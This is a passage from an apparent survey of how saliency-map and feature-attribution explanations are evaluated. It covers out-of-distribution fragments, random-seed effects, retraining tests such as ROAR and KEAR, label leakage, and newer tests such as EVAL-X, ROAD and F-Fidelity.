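A version with two features suggests that the test was right about the model. Let the label be the sign of a random number $z$, and let $\eta$ be noise, with both drawn from a standard normal distribution:

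$$x_1=0.1z+\eta\qquad x_2=\eta$$

$x_2$ alone doesn't predict the label, but a model that computes $x_1-x_2$ cancels the noise and gets every label right. If $x_2$ is replaced by its average, zero, the noise returns and accuracy falls to about 53%, so the model did depend on $x_2$. In the original dataset, a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features, but that doesn't change what the first model used.

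The reply still leaves the problem that the fill itself can change a prediction, when people who read a saliency map want to know about the effect of the missing content. For example, black patches led Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 to label a flatworm a crossword puzzle. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses random removal to estimate how much of a change comes from unfamiliarity, and checks how far saliency methods differ from that baseline.

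### What people take a score to mean

Hase and colleagues offer a stronger argument, which can be set out in four steps:

1. A fragment is unlike the inputs the model trained on.
2. The training data therefore do little to determine the model's output on it. More depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and on design choices such as the architecture.
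3. People take a saliency map, and any score for it, to reflect what the model has learned from data to treat as evidence.
4. The score therefore tells people something different from what they think it does.

They call such explanations "socially misaligned", borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

One example uses BERT, a language model, trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token. This produces the same input for every word, and the training data contained no labelled example of that input.

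Suppose the model's confidence in "positive" is 0.95 for "delightful". If one training run happens to give the mask token 0.90, the word appears to contribute 0.05. If another run gives the token 0.30, the same word appears to contribute 0.65. (BERT does see mask tokens in its original training, when it learns to guess hidden words, so its answer may not be pure chance. But that training doesn't link the token to a sentiment.)

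This is an extreme case because none of the original input remains. An isolation test keeps some words or pixels that the model learned about, so the effect of the random seed has to be measured.

### How much depends on the random seed

The seed can matter a lot. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 BERT classifiers on MNLI, changing only the final layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test items. McCoy et al. also tested them on sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. On pairs that swap subject and object in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

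However, the classifiers were fairly consistent on five of the six broad categories of such pairs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) treats variation between models as a general problem. Models that do equally well on ordinary test data behave differently under stress tests because of arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

Those test items were grammatical sentences, which are less strange than fragments. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Carter and colleagues, a ResNet18 did badly on real fragments selected for another ResNet18 with a different seed. But fragments that were not tailored to one network by a search may transfer better.

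Kang and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. If outputs on unfamiliar inputs drift towards the class frequencies, the training data determine those outputs. Design choices also predictably affect the outputs that networks default to on such inputs. In one set of experiments, the networks predicted a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so that abstaining would be the cautious default.

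These results weaken the claim that chance decides the output, but they don't show that the isolation test works, because a score that mostly reflects class frequencies gives as little information about the fragment as one that reflects the seed.

### Making fragments familiar

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on fragments, so that they are no longer unfamiliar when the test begins. They first compared five ways of removing words:

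| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Mask token | A mask token in place of each removed word |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of each removed word's numerical representation |
| Slicing out | A shorter text with the gaps closed |
| Attention mask | The full text, with the removed words hidden from the attention layers |
| Marginalising | Likely replacement words from a language model, with the predictions averaged |

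They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten seeds each on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell.

Attention masks and mask tokens lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it is the only one of the five that gives the model ordinary-looking text.

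That comparison was uneven. The researchers took a majority vote over ten random removals from each text for the other four methods, but used only one for marginalising because it was so slow. Ten removals together reveal much more of a text than one does. Replacement words can also add false evidence, for example if the language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull".

The researchers then trained new models on batches that contained each text twice, once in full and once with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, with the same label on both copies. A fragment therefore kept its label even if it had lost the decisive word. If "a man" appears in fragments with all three SNLI labels, the model learns to spread its confidence across them, and it can still be confident on fragments that do predict the label. Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning, by contrast, rewarded uncertainty on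 every reduced input.

Training on fragments lowered accuracy on full texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. On SNLI, it made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to removed words. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods compared, which didn't include marginalising because it was too slow.

### One rise vanished and another survived

Hase and colleagues then measured sufficiency for ten models of each kind on every dataset. Sufficiency is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the kept part, and they averaged it over fragments that kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

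The random search tries 1,000 random fragments of each size and keeps the one that gives the highest model confidence, so its results are much better than those of a typical random fragment. A second method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random fragments and repeatedly swaps kept tokens for hidden ones, accepting only changes that improve the score. The scores below are in percentage points, and a negative score means confidence rose.

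| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Random search, ordinary model | Random search, trained on fragments | Local search, ordinary model | Local search, trained on fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | about 10 | −0.91 | 2.70 | −0.91 | 2.68 |
| SNLI | 24 | −1.54 | 15.38 | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| BoolQ | 120 | −0.58 | −2.51 | −1.17 | −3.52 |
| FEVER | 279 | −1.51 | −1.24 | −2.04 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | 315 | −7.42 | −5.97 | −10.17 | −9.77 |
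| Evidence Inference | 482 | −17.05 | −12.69 | −20.76 | −20.33 |

On SNLI, the ordinary models were 1.54 points more confident on the selected fragments than on the full texts. This apparent rise disappeared in the models trained on fragments, which were 15.38 points less confident on the fragments. A poor search is unlikely to explain the drop. A 5% fragment of a 24-token text has two tokens, and 1,000 random tries would find nearly all of the 276 possible pairs. On SST-2, the texts were short enough to check every fragment, and even the best ones scored 2.68 on average.

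The SNLI result strongly supports one part of the objection, that training on full texts leaves a model's response to fragments largely undetermined. The two kinds of model had almost the same accuracy on full texts, 85.84% and 85.08%, but their sufficiency scores differed by about 17 points. When the training data included fragments, the models learned to treat a few words as often insufficient to determine the answer.

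The result is weaker evidence that the random seed was responsible. The rise was an average over ten seeds, with a margin of error of ±0.96 points, compared with ±1.39 for the models trained on fragments. If chance decided the outputs on unfamiliar inputs, one might expect wider margins for the ordinary models. For random search, their margins were wider only on Evidence Inference. These margins combine variation between seeds and between texts, and an average over 500 texts can hide large effects on individual ones, so they don't rule out an effect of the seed. But overconfidence shared by all the ordinary models seems a better explanation of the SNLI result than chance.

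On Evidence Inference, where the model judges from a clinical-trial report how a treatment affected an outcome, the local search found that confidence rose by 20.76 points before training on fragments and 20.33 after it. General unfamiliarity with short texts can't explain a rise that remains after training on them. Hase and colleagues also found the rise in log-odds, which don't level off near 0 and 1 as probabilities do. The score for the models trained on fragments was −1.44, meaning the odds of the predicted answer rose about fourfold.

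Survival doesn't prove that the fragments explain the predictions, because several other causes remain:

- The models were less than 60% accurate, so their starting confidence may have been low.
- A trial report may cover several outcomes, and removing the irrelevant ones could remove evidence for rival answers.
- The model always saw the full question, so some of its confidence may have come from there.
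- A 482-token text has more than $10^{40}$ possible 5% fragments, and a search can find unusual ones that random training never covered.

The difference between the two searches fits the last of these. After training on fragments, the rise found by random search shrank from 17.05 to 12.69 points, while the rise found by the more powerful local search barely shrank.

The rise disappeared on the two datasets with the shortest texts, which are also the two without a separate question. It remained on the other four and grew on BoolQ. Six datasets are too few to show whether text length or the separate question explains the difference, but the results show that a rise on a fragment can't be dismissed just because the fragment is unfamiliar.

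Training models on fragments also reversed the ranking of two explanation methods, Anchors and LIME. On ordinary SNLI models, Anchors, which looks for words that preserve the prediction when others change, scored 11.93 and LIME scored 20.00. On models trained on fragments, Anchors scored 30.96 and LIME scored 27.08. Both methods produced new explanations for the fragment-trained models, so the reversal could come from the explanations as well as from the test.

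### Where training on random fragments falls short

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that random fragments differ from those an explanation method selects. Matching them more closely would mean running the method throughout training, which could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. They tried using real explanations only in the last round of training. The scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models, which they interpreted as a sign that these models had become less robust to fragments.

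The sizes of the training fragments matter too. *Hide&Seek* (2026) discusses REAL-x, whose predictor trains on inputs that keep each feature with probability one half. REAL-x performs worse than comparable methods, probably because the very sparse inputs its predictor receives later are still out of distribution. With a 24-token text, such training would leave two or fewer tokens only about once in 56,000 examples. Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by training on the same shares of the input that they test.

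A model can also learn to infer missing words from the surrounding text. In pilot experiments for *RORA* (2024), which evaluates written explanations, models trained on masked text did this using grammar. For instance, a masked token before a main verb in an unexpected tense probably replaces a negation. A fragment could then support the right answer through a word the test was supposed to have removed.

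Another limitation is that training on fragments produces a different model. Hase and colleagues recommend using that model for the task, so that the explanations describe the model people rely on. This doesn't help someone who needs to explain a model already in use. Training on fragments is still a useful check for researchers who compare evaluation methods, and *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) repeats some of its experiments on models trained with masked inputs.

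### A strange response is still the model's response

Some researchers defend using unfamiliar inputs to study a model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. The features of a real object may depend on one another, but a researcher can set the numbers fed to the model independently. To drop a feature, Janzing and colleagues therefore draw its value from its overall distribution, regardless of the values of the features they keep.

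Their example is the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, whose two features are each 0 or 1 and always equal in the data. Suppose both are 1 and an isolation test keeps only $x_2$. A fill that follows the data must set $x_1$ to 1, so $x_2$ looks sufficient, like the snow that the polar bear classifier ignored. If $x_1$ is drawn independently, the average output is 0.5, the same as when neither feature is kept. This correctly shows that $x_2$ has no effect, but half the draws produce a combination that never occurs in the data.

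In the example, a model that uses only $x_1$ and a model that uses only $x_2$ give identical outputs on every input that occurs, so no test limited to those inputs can distinguish them.

In a trained model, however, the random seed may decide which feature matters. Take the linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and train it by gradient descent on squared error to output the features' shared value. Because the two features are always equal, both weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays the same. Training ends when they add up to 1. If the starting weights were $a$ and $b$, the final weights are

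$$w_1=\frac{1+a-b}{2}\qquad w_2=\frac{1-a+b}{2}$$

Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 give $w_1=0.7$, while −0.2 and 0.4 give $w_1=0.2$. Both models fit the data perfectly. An isolation test that keeps $x_1=1$ and sets $x_2$ to 0 returns 0.7 for the first model and 0.2 for the second.

Each result is a fact about the model, as Janzing and colleagues would emphasise, but it also depends on the random seed, as Hase and colleagues would object. An engineer who needs to know what happens if the sensor for $x_2$ fails should care about the 0.7, but a scientist cannot use it to learn which feature carries information about the label.

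In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. One version breaks the links between features, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, and the other preserves them. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two depends on the application.

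Their "true to the model" case is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending site, and replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their average values, starting with the most important. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by the version that breaks the links between features. The test somewhat favours that version, because changing one feature while leaving the others alone also breaks those links. But a bank's model would respond to an edited application in the same way.

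Their "true to the data" case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that preserves the links between genes found more of the 40, because it shares credit among correlated genes even when the model uses only one of them. The version that breaks the links also improved when the model itself spread its weights over correlated genes.

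Both experiments used linear models, in which a given change to one feature always has the same effect on the output. This isn't true of neural networks, so the loan result is weaker support for testing them on fragments. Chen and colleagues still think that being true to the model is the best choice for most explanations of AI systems.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, distinguishes unusual inputs from impossible ones. In a test on US census data, adding random noise to the features broke physical constraints in 72.86% of the generated records, for example by making capital gains negative. Preserving the correlations between features didn't reduce the violations, which occurred in 73.20% of records. Burger argues that the right inputs depend on the purpose, and that describing behaviour on plausible cases may require different inputs from probing hypothetical changes.

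By this standard, a fragment of a photograph on a black background is unusual but still a valid image. A camera with a partly covered lens could produce something similar, and the model's response would then matter in practice, but few cameras would produce an image of 51 scattered pixels.

### Ruling out unfamiliar inputs by definition

Feature attribution is the task of scoring how much each feature influenced a prediction. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) define it so that a score is valid only if the data distribution supports it. This definition rules out methods that build explanations from synthetic or out-of-distribution inputs, such as LIME and the usual form of SHAP, and it would also rule out saliency maps based on fragments.

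Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, never runs the model on an altered input. It takes the model's predictions on a dataset and checks whether a feature's value is more typical of inputs with the predicted class than of inputs with other classes. For feature $s$ of an input $x$, the score is

$$I(x,s)=p^s(x\mid\text{predicted class})-p^s(x\mid\text{other classes})$$

where $p^s$ is the estimated density of that feature's values. With the two features that are always equal, DFAX gives both the same score whether the model reads $x_1$, $x_2$ or a mixture. The definition avoids the strange inputs, but it also gives up the question of which feature the model reads.

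Li and Ting acknowledge that LIME and similar methods have a different aim, understanding the model over its whole input space. They think this aim has limited practical use because people mostly want to understand a model on the kind of data it was built for. That is a reasonable judgement about what people need in many applications, but the definition doesn't prove it. The definition also accepts a version of Shapley values that retrains the model on every subset of features, even though those scores partly describe the retrained models.

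A better reason to distrust unfamiliar inputs is that a dishonest developer can exploit them. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses attacks in which a model bases its decisions on a protected attribute such as race, but the explanations show the attribute as unimportant. Such a model can behave differently on the synthetic inputs that explanation methods use, like the wrapper Hsia and colleagues built to cheat text benchmarks. The paper therefore proposes that an explanation's score should not change when the model's behaviour changes only outside the data distribution.

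Isolation scores generally break this rule because they depend on the model's response to fragments. Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, measures how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the model's outputs across a dataset. In their experiments, AXE detected the attack. But a score that ignores behaviour outside the data cannot distinguish the model that reads $x_1$ from the one that reads $x_2$.

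According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), breaking the links between features and preserving them give the same value in general only when the features are independent. Neighbouring pixels and words rarely are, so anyone running an isolation test has to choose whether to preserve the links, often by choosing what replaces the removed parts. Surroundings taken from unrelated photographs are suitable for studying what the classifier responds to, while surroundings generated to match the fragment are suitable for studying what the fragment predicts in real photographs.

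## Retraining on the kept parts

Hase and colleagues made fragments familiar to the model by training it on random ones. In an older and more widely used approach, researchers train a new network on the fragments that a saliency map selects and judge the map by that network's accuracy.

### Removing and keeping

Hooker and colleagues tried this in two directions. Their keep-and-retrain test has four steps:

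1. Train a network on ordinary images and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, keep the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10%, and replace the rest with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) replaces the highest-scoring pixels instead of keeping them, so accuracy should fall if the map is good. Both tests measure how often newly trained networks predict the correct label, rather than the original network's confidence.

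The researchers ran 18 saliency methods and variants on three photo collections, including ImageNet and Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs. Integrated Gradients brightens the image step by step from black, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by its change in brightness. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad run a method on several noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. The table compares networks trained on the top 10% of pixels with networks trained on the bottom 10%, which are the pixels left after ROAR removes the top 90%.

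| Method | Birdsnap, top 10% | Birdsnap, bottom 10% | ImageNet, top 10% | ImageNet, bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 37.24 | 38.12 | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 62.59 | 59.76 | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 55.32 | 12.40 | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 55.03 | 9.23 | 53.38 | 10.41 |

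Hooker and colleagues based their conclusions on removal because it separated the methods more clearly than keep-and-retrain, which they call "a far weaker discriminator". They conclude that finding pixels worth keeping is an easier task. In the removal test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random order, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better.

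A wide spread of scores doesn't show that a test measures the right thing, though, and two results in the table are odd. Models retrained on the bottom 10% of pixels, as ranked by Integrated Gradients, had almost the same accuracy as models retrained on the top 10%, and on Birdsnap both were far above the random baseline. VarGrad, which did best on the removal test on ImageNet, scored ten points below the random baseline on the keeping test.

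The second oddity may come from the layout of the pixels. A random 10% covers the whole photograph and works somewhat like a low-resolution copy. VarGrad's top pixels are more concentrated, and neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. If this explanation is right, a map can score worse than a random ordering on keep-and-retrain even though it marks what the original network used.

### Negative scores that survive removal

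In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the first oddity, which they call the sign issue. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against a class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels are removed last, although they can contain a lot of information about the class.

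Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes. Water appears in 90% of the duck photographs, 40% of the goose photographs and no others. A photograph with water has a 0.4/1.3, or 31%, chance of showing a goose. A network will tend to treat water as evidence for "duck", so water gets positive scores in duck photographs and negative scores in goose photographs. ROAR removes the water from the duck photographs and leaves it in the goose photographs, so every altered photograph with water shows a goose. The retrained network learns this rule, its accuracy stays high, and the map gets a bad score.

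Even pixels on the object itself can get negative scores when a method explains the softmax probability. Lerma and Lucas's rule implies this for tiny changes, and Cai and colleagues prove an exact version for a whole patch. If $\xi_k$ is the amount that the patch adds to the logit for class $k$, and $p_k$ the probability of class $k$ without it, the patch lowers the confidence in class $y$ when

$$e^{\xi_y}<\sum_{k\neq y}\frac{p_k}{1-p_y}\,e^{\xi_k}$$

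If a patch adds 1 to the logit of "goose" and 2 to the logit of "duck", and "duck" holds 90% of the remaining probability, the left side is 2.7 and the right side is at least 6.7. The patch therefore lowers the probability of "goose" even though it raises its logit.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative scores, so the sign issue does not affect them. Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR looked so discriminating because Hooker and colleagues had mixed signed and unsigned maps. The table fits this argument, as does Hooker and colleagues' finding that simply squaring the scores, which removes their signs, improved every basic method under ROAR.

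### KEAR and its cheaper version

One remedy is to remove pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, as in KEAR, Hooker and colleagues' second test. To do well on ROAR, a map must mark everything informative about the class. KEAR tests only whether the marked pixels are useful, so it doesn't penalise a map for leaving out duplicate evidence.

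Retraining is slow, and it requires a saliency map for every training image. KAFT-C, a faster version, fine-tunes only the final layer of the original network on the kept pixels. It is about 100 times faster than KEAR because it uses a tenth of the training images and makes a tenth as many passes through them.

The extended version of the paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), reports the accuracies when 10% of the pixels remain. Its version of SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input without squaring them. STL-10 is another set of small photographs.

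| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST, KEAR (higher is better) | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| MNIST, KAFT-C (higher is better) | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
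| CIFAR-10, KAFT-C | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL-10, KEAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |
| STL-10, KAFT-C | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |

Under ROAR, every method did worse than random order, and the ranking of the methods changed between datasets. Under KEAR and KAFT-C, Integrated Gradients ranked first every time, followed by SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. Cai and colleagues had expected this order on theoretical grounds and treat the match as support for tests that keep the highlighted parts.

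That argument is partly circular because it judges the test by the same methods the test is meant to evaluate. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients' lead under KEAR was also smaller than the variation between training runs. Keeping SmoothGrad's bottom 10% of pixels gave slightly higher accuracy than keeping its top 10% (84.16% against 83.45%), so KEAR would have rated the map slightly better if its pixel ranking had been reversed.

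Cai and colleagues suggest comparing the two directions, because a good map's top pixels should yield higher accuracy than its bottom ones. Integrated Gradients passes this test on all three datasets, while the other two methods pass it only on MNIST. This comparison is better evidence for Integrated Gradients than the KEAR scores alone.

KAFT-C separates the methods more than KEAR does, but its accuracies on photographs are low. Its frozen layers were never trained on fragments, so part of the original problem returns. A low score may mean that the map highlighted the wrong parts or that those layers can't process the parts it highlighted.

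Cai and colleagues ran KAFT-C on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer. With 10% of the pixels kept, Integrated Gradients scored 24.74% on ResNet-50, compared with 12.98% for random order. On Swin-T, it scored only 9.92%, compared with 8.01% for random order. A version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise along the path from a black image scored 35.61% on ResNet-50 and 42.92% on Swin-T.

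The researchers suggest that effects can cancel out along the direct path. The function $(x_1-x_2)^2$ stays at 0 along the direct path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs score 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. Noise pushes the path off this line. The researchers also show Swin-T maps that highlight uninformative areas, so the low score may well reflect bad maps. As with insertion curves, the result depends on the share of pixels kept. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad scored below random order with half the pixels kept and above it with 10%.

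### A label hidden in the choice of pixels

Retraining has another weakness, label leakage. Suppose a map for photographs of cats and dogs always keeps one pixel, on the left edge for cats and on the right edge for dogs, and turns everything else grey. A new network can classify every photograph correctly from the pixel's position alone. Keep-and-retrain then gives the map a perfect score, even though the map contains no evidence of what the original network used.

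*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), a paper on a saliency method, warned that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained network extra cues.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and chooses which parts to keep, and a predictor classifies the input from those parts. With one such method, L2X, the selector kept a single pixel of each MNIST digit, and the predictor was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw whole digits.

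The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector penalized for each feature it keeps will keep at most one.

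Leakage can also hide a feature that matters. In a patient with chest pain, troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may determine which scan is informative. A selector could keep the heart scan when troponin is abnormal and the chest X-ray when it is normal. The predictor could then infer the troponin result from which scan it received. The kept scan would look sufficient, even though the prediction also relied on the troponin result.

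### An evaluator that never sees the selections

To detect leakage, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluation network, EVAL-X, on random fragments. For every training input $x$ with label $y$, they keep each feature with probability one half. If $r$ is the random mask and $m(x,r)$ the masked input, EVAL-X learns a distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

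Because the masks are random, their shape is unrelated to the label, so EVAL-X can't learn to predict the label from the shape. The researchers then give EVAL-X the parts of the input that each method selected.

| Method, on MNIST | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-x | 93.8% | 86.7% |

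The first three methods train the selector and predictor together. REAL-x, the researchers' own method, trains its predictor on random fragments, so it had an advantage on a test built the same way. The pattern also appeared in chest X-rays, where L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% on a task with two roughly equal classes. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays and put REAL-x first almost every time. Their ranking shows that REAL-x's selections made medical sense, but it doesn't test their faithfulness.

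EVAL-X shares REAL-X's weakness on very sparse inputs, because the random masks used in training leave about 392 of 784 pixels. The 11.4% for L2X is close to what a network would score by always giving the same answer. That low score is fair for one pixel, which can hardly identify a digit, but EVAL-X could also give a low score to a small fragment that contains good evidence.

EVAL-X can also miss leakage. Hsia and colleagues built explanations of film-review classifications using only the predicted label and how strongly each word was associated with it, without testing how the model responded to any word. With ten words kept, EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate on these explanations, which was above the cutoff, so it didn't detect leakage. The words were real evidence about the label, and EVAL-X had learned to use them from training on random subsets of words. But the explanations had no connection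 to how the model had reached its prediction.

*Don't be fooled* (2023) finds a related sign of leakage in methods that build a separate map for each class. When the map was for the true class, an evaluation network predicted better from the kept features than from the full input. A map for "cat" can keep the evidence for a cat and leave out the evidence against it, so choosing the map for the true class reveals part of the answer. The network's estimation error was smaller than the gain, which suggests that leakage was the main cause. Methods that explain all the class probabilities at once did not show the effect.

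The networks that Carter and colleagues retrained on 5% of CIFAR-10's pixels could also have learned the class from the pixels' positions.

### Hiding the mask

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much class information a mask contains by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel colours. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

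They use mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image, then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information from the filled image once the mask is known, the second is the information from the mask alone, and the third is what the mask would add to the filled image. With a flat grey fill, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the information in the mask. In the cats and dogs example, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so all the apparent evidence comes from the mask.

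Rong and colleagues therefore make the mask hard to see. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting the four direct neighbours twice as much as the diagonal ones, and add a little noise. If some of those neighbours are also missing, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. The fill uses only the pixels that remain, unlike a blurred copy of the photograph.

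Across eight saliency methods, the new fill raised the rank correlation between the removal and keeping tests from −0.01 with a flat fill to 0.61. For the keeping test, it raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.09 to 0.94. The researchers therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD. ROAD tests the original network and took 33 seconds per saliency method, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

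The 0.94 shows that retraining rarely changed the order of the methods, but not that the network's confidence on a filled image is meaningful. All eight methods were variants of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, which tend to highlight scattered pixels. Around a compact Grad-CAM region, the same fill would spread the edge colours into a large smooth area, which a network could probably still recognise as filled. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

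### Limiting how much disappears

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines fine-tuning on random masks with a limit on how much of the input a test can remove. They fine-tune one copy of the network on inputs missing up to a fraction $\beta$ of their parts, then use that copy to evaluate every saliency method. The masks don't depend on any saliency map, so the copy can't learn to decode information from which parts a map keeps.

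In the keeping test, they remove parts at random from outside the highlighted region. If the input has $n$ parts, the map highlights $s$ of them, and the researchers want to remove a share $\alpha_0$ of the others, the share they actually remove is

$$\alpha=\min\left(\alpha_0,\;\frac{\beta n}{n-s}\right)$$

With 1,000 pixels, 200 of them highlighted, and $\beta = 0.1$, the test removes at most 100 of the other 800, whereas a full isolation test would remove all 800. The limit keeps the input familiar to the model, but most of the background stays visible, so the test doesn't show whether the highlighted part is sufficient.

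To check the score, Zheng and colleagues replaced growing shares of a saliency map with noise, which gave them a series of maps with a known order of quality. They compared each test's ranking with that order. Perfect agreement is 1 for tests that keep the highlighted part and −1 for tests that remove it. The Boiler dataset contains sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults.

| Data and map | Test | Original network | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
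|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Keeping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Removal | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | Keeping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | Removal | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |
| Boiler, Integrated Gradients | Keeping | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Boiler, Integrated Gradients | Removal | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity helped with removal on images and with keeping on the sensor data. On images, the keeping test ranked the maps perfectly without any training on fragments. That is encouraging for ordinary isolation tests, but the noise used to make the bad maps may have made them easy to rank. Grad-CAM highlights a compact region, and adding noise presumably scatters the selected pixels. Scattered pixels on a blank canvas may be harder for a network to recognise, whatever they show. The same effect could explain why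 removal ranked the CIFAR-100 maps almost backwards, since scattered holes disrupt a network more than one large hole. A fairer way to make a bad map would be to move the highlighted region to the wrong place without changing its shape.

### Which network the score describes

Most of these repairs evaluate a different network from the one whose prediction needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but defend ROAR by arguing that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. Tests that keep the highlighted pixels have no equivalent defence, because high accuracy after retraining shows only that some network can learn to use the information in those pixels, which the original network may have ignored.

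The polar bear classifier relies on the bear and ignores the snow. If a map highlights only snow, a new network trained on the kept parts will learn to predict "polar bear" from snow, and the map will pass. The map might also pass under KAFT-C, because the frozen layers may detect snow even if the original final layer never used it.

*GANMEX* (2020) similarly regards ROAR as mainly an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. Such a score reflects the data rather than the model, so it does little to help explain one network's diagnosis.

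Training the evaluation network to imitate the original network's predictions, instead of the true labels, makes the two networks more similar. Jethani and colleagues' definition of a good selection allows this. The problem with the snow remains, because snow also predicts the original network's output as long as bears and snow appear together. Of the methods here, only ROAD leaves the original network unchanged, and it still depends on that network's response to filled images.

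### Networks that mask their own input

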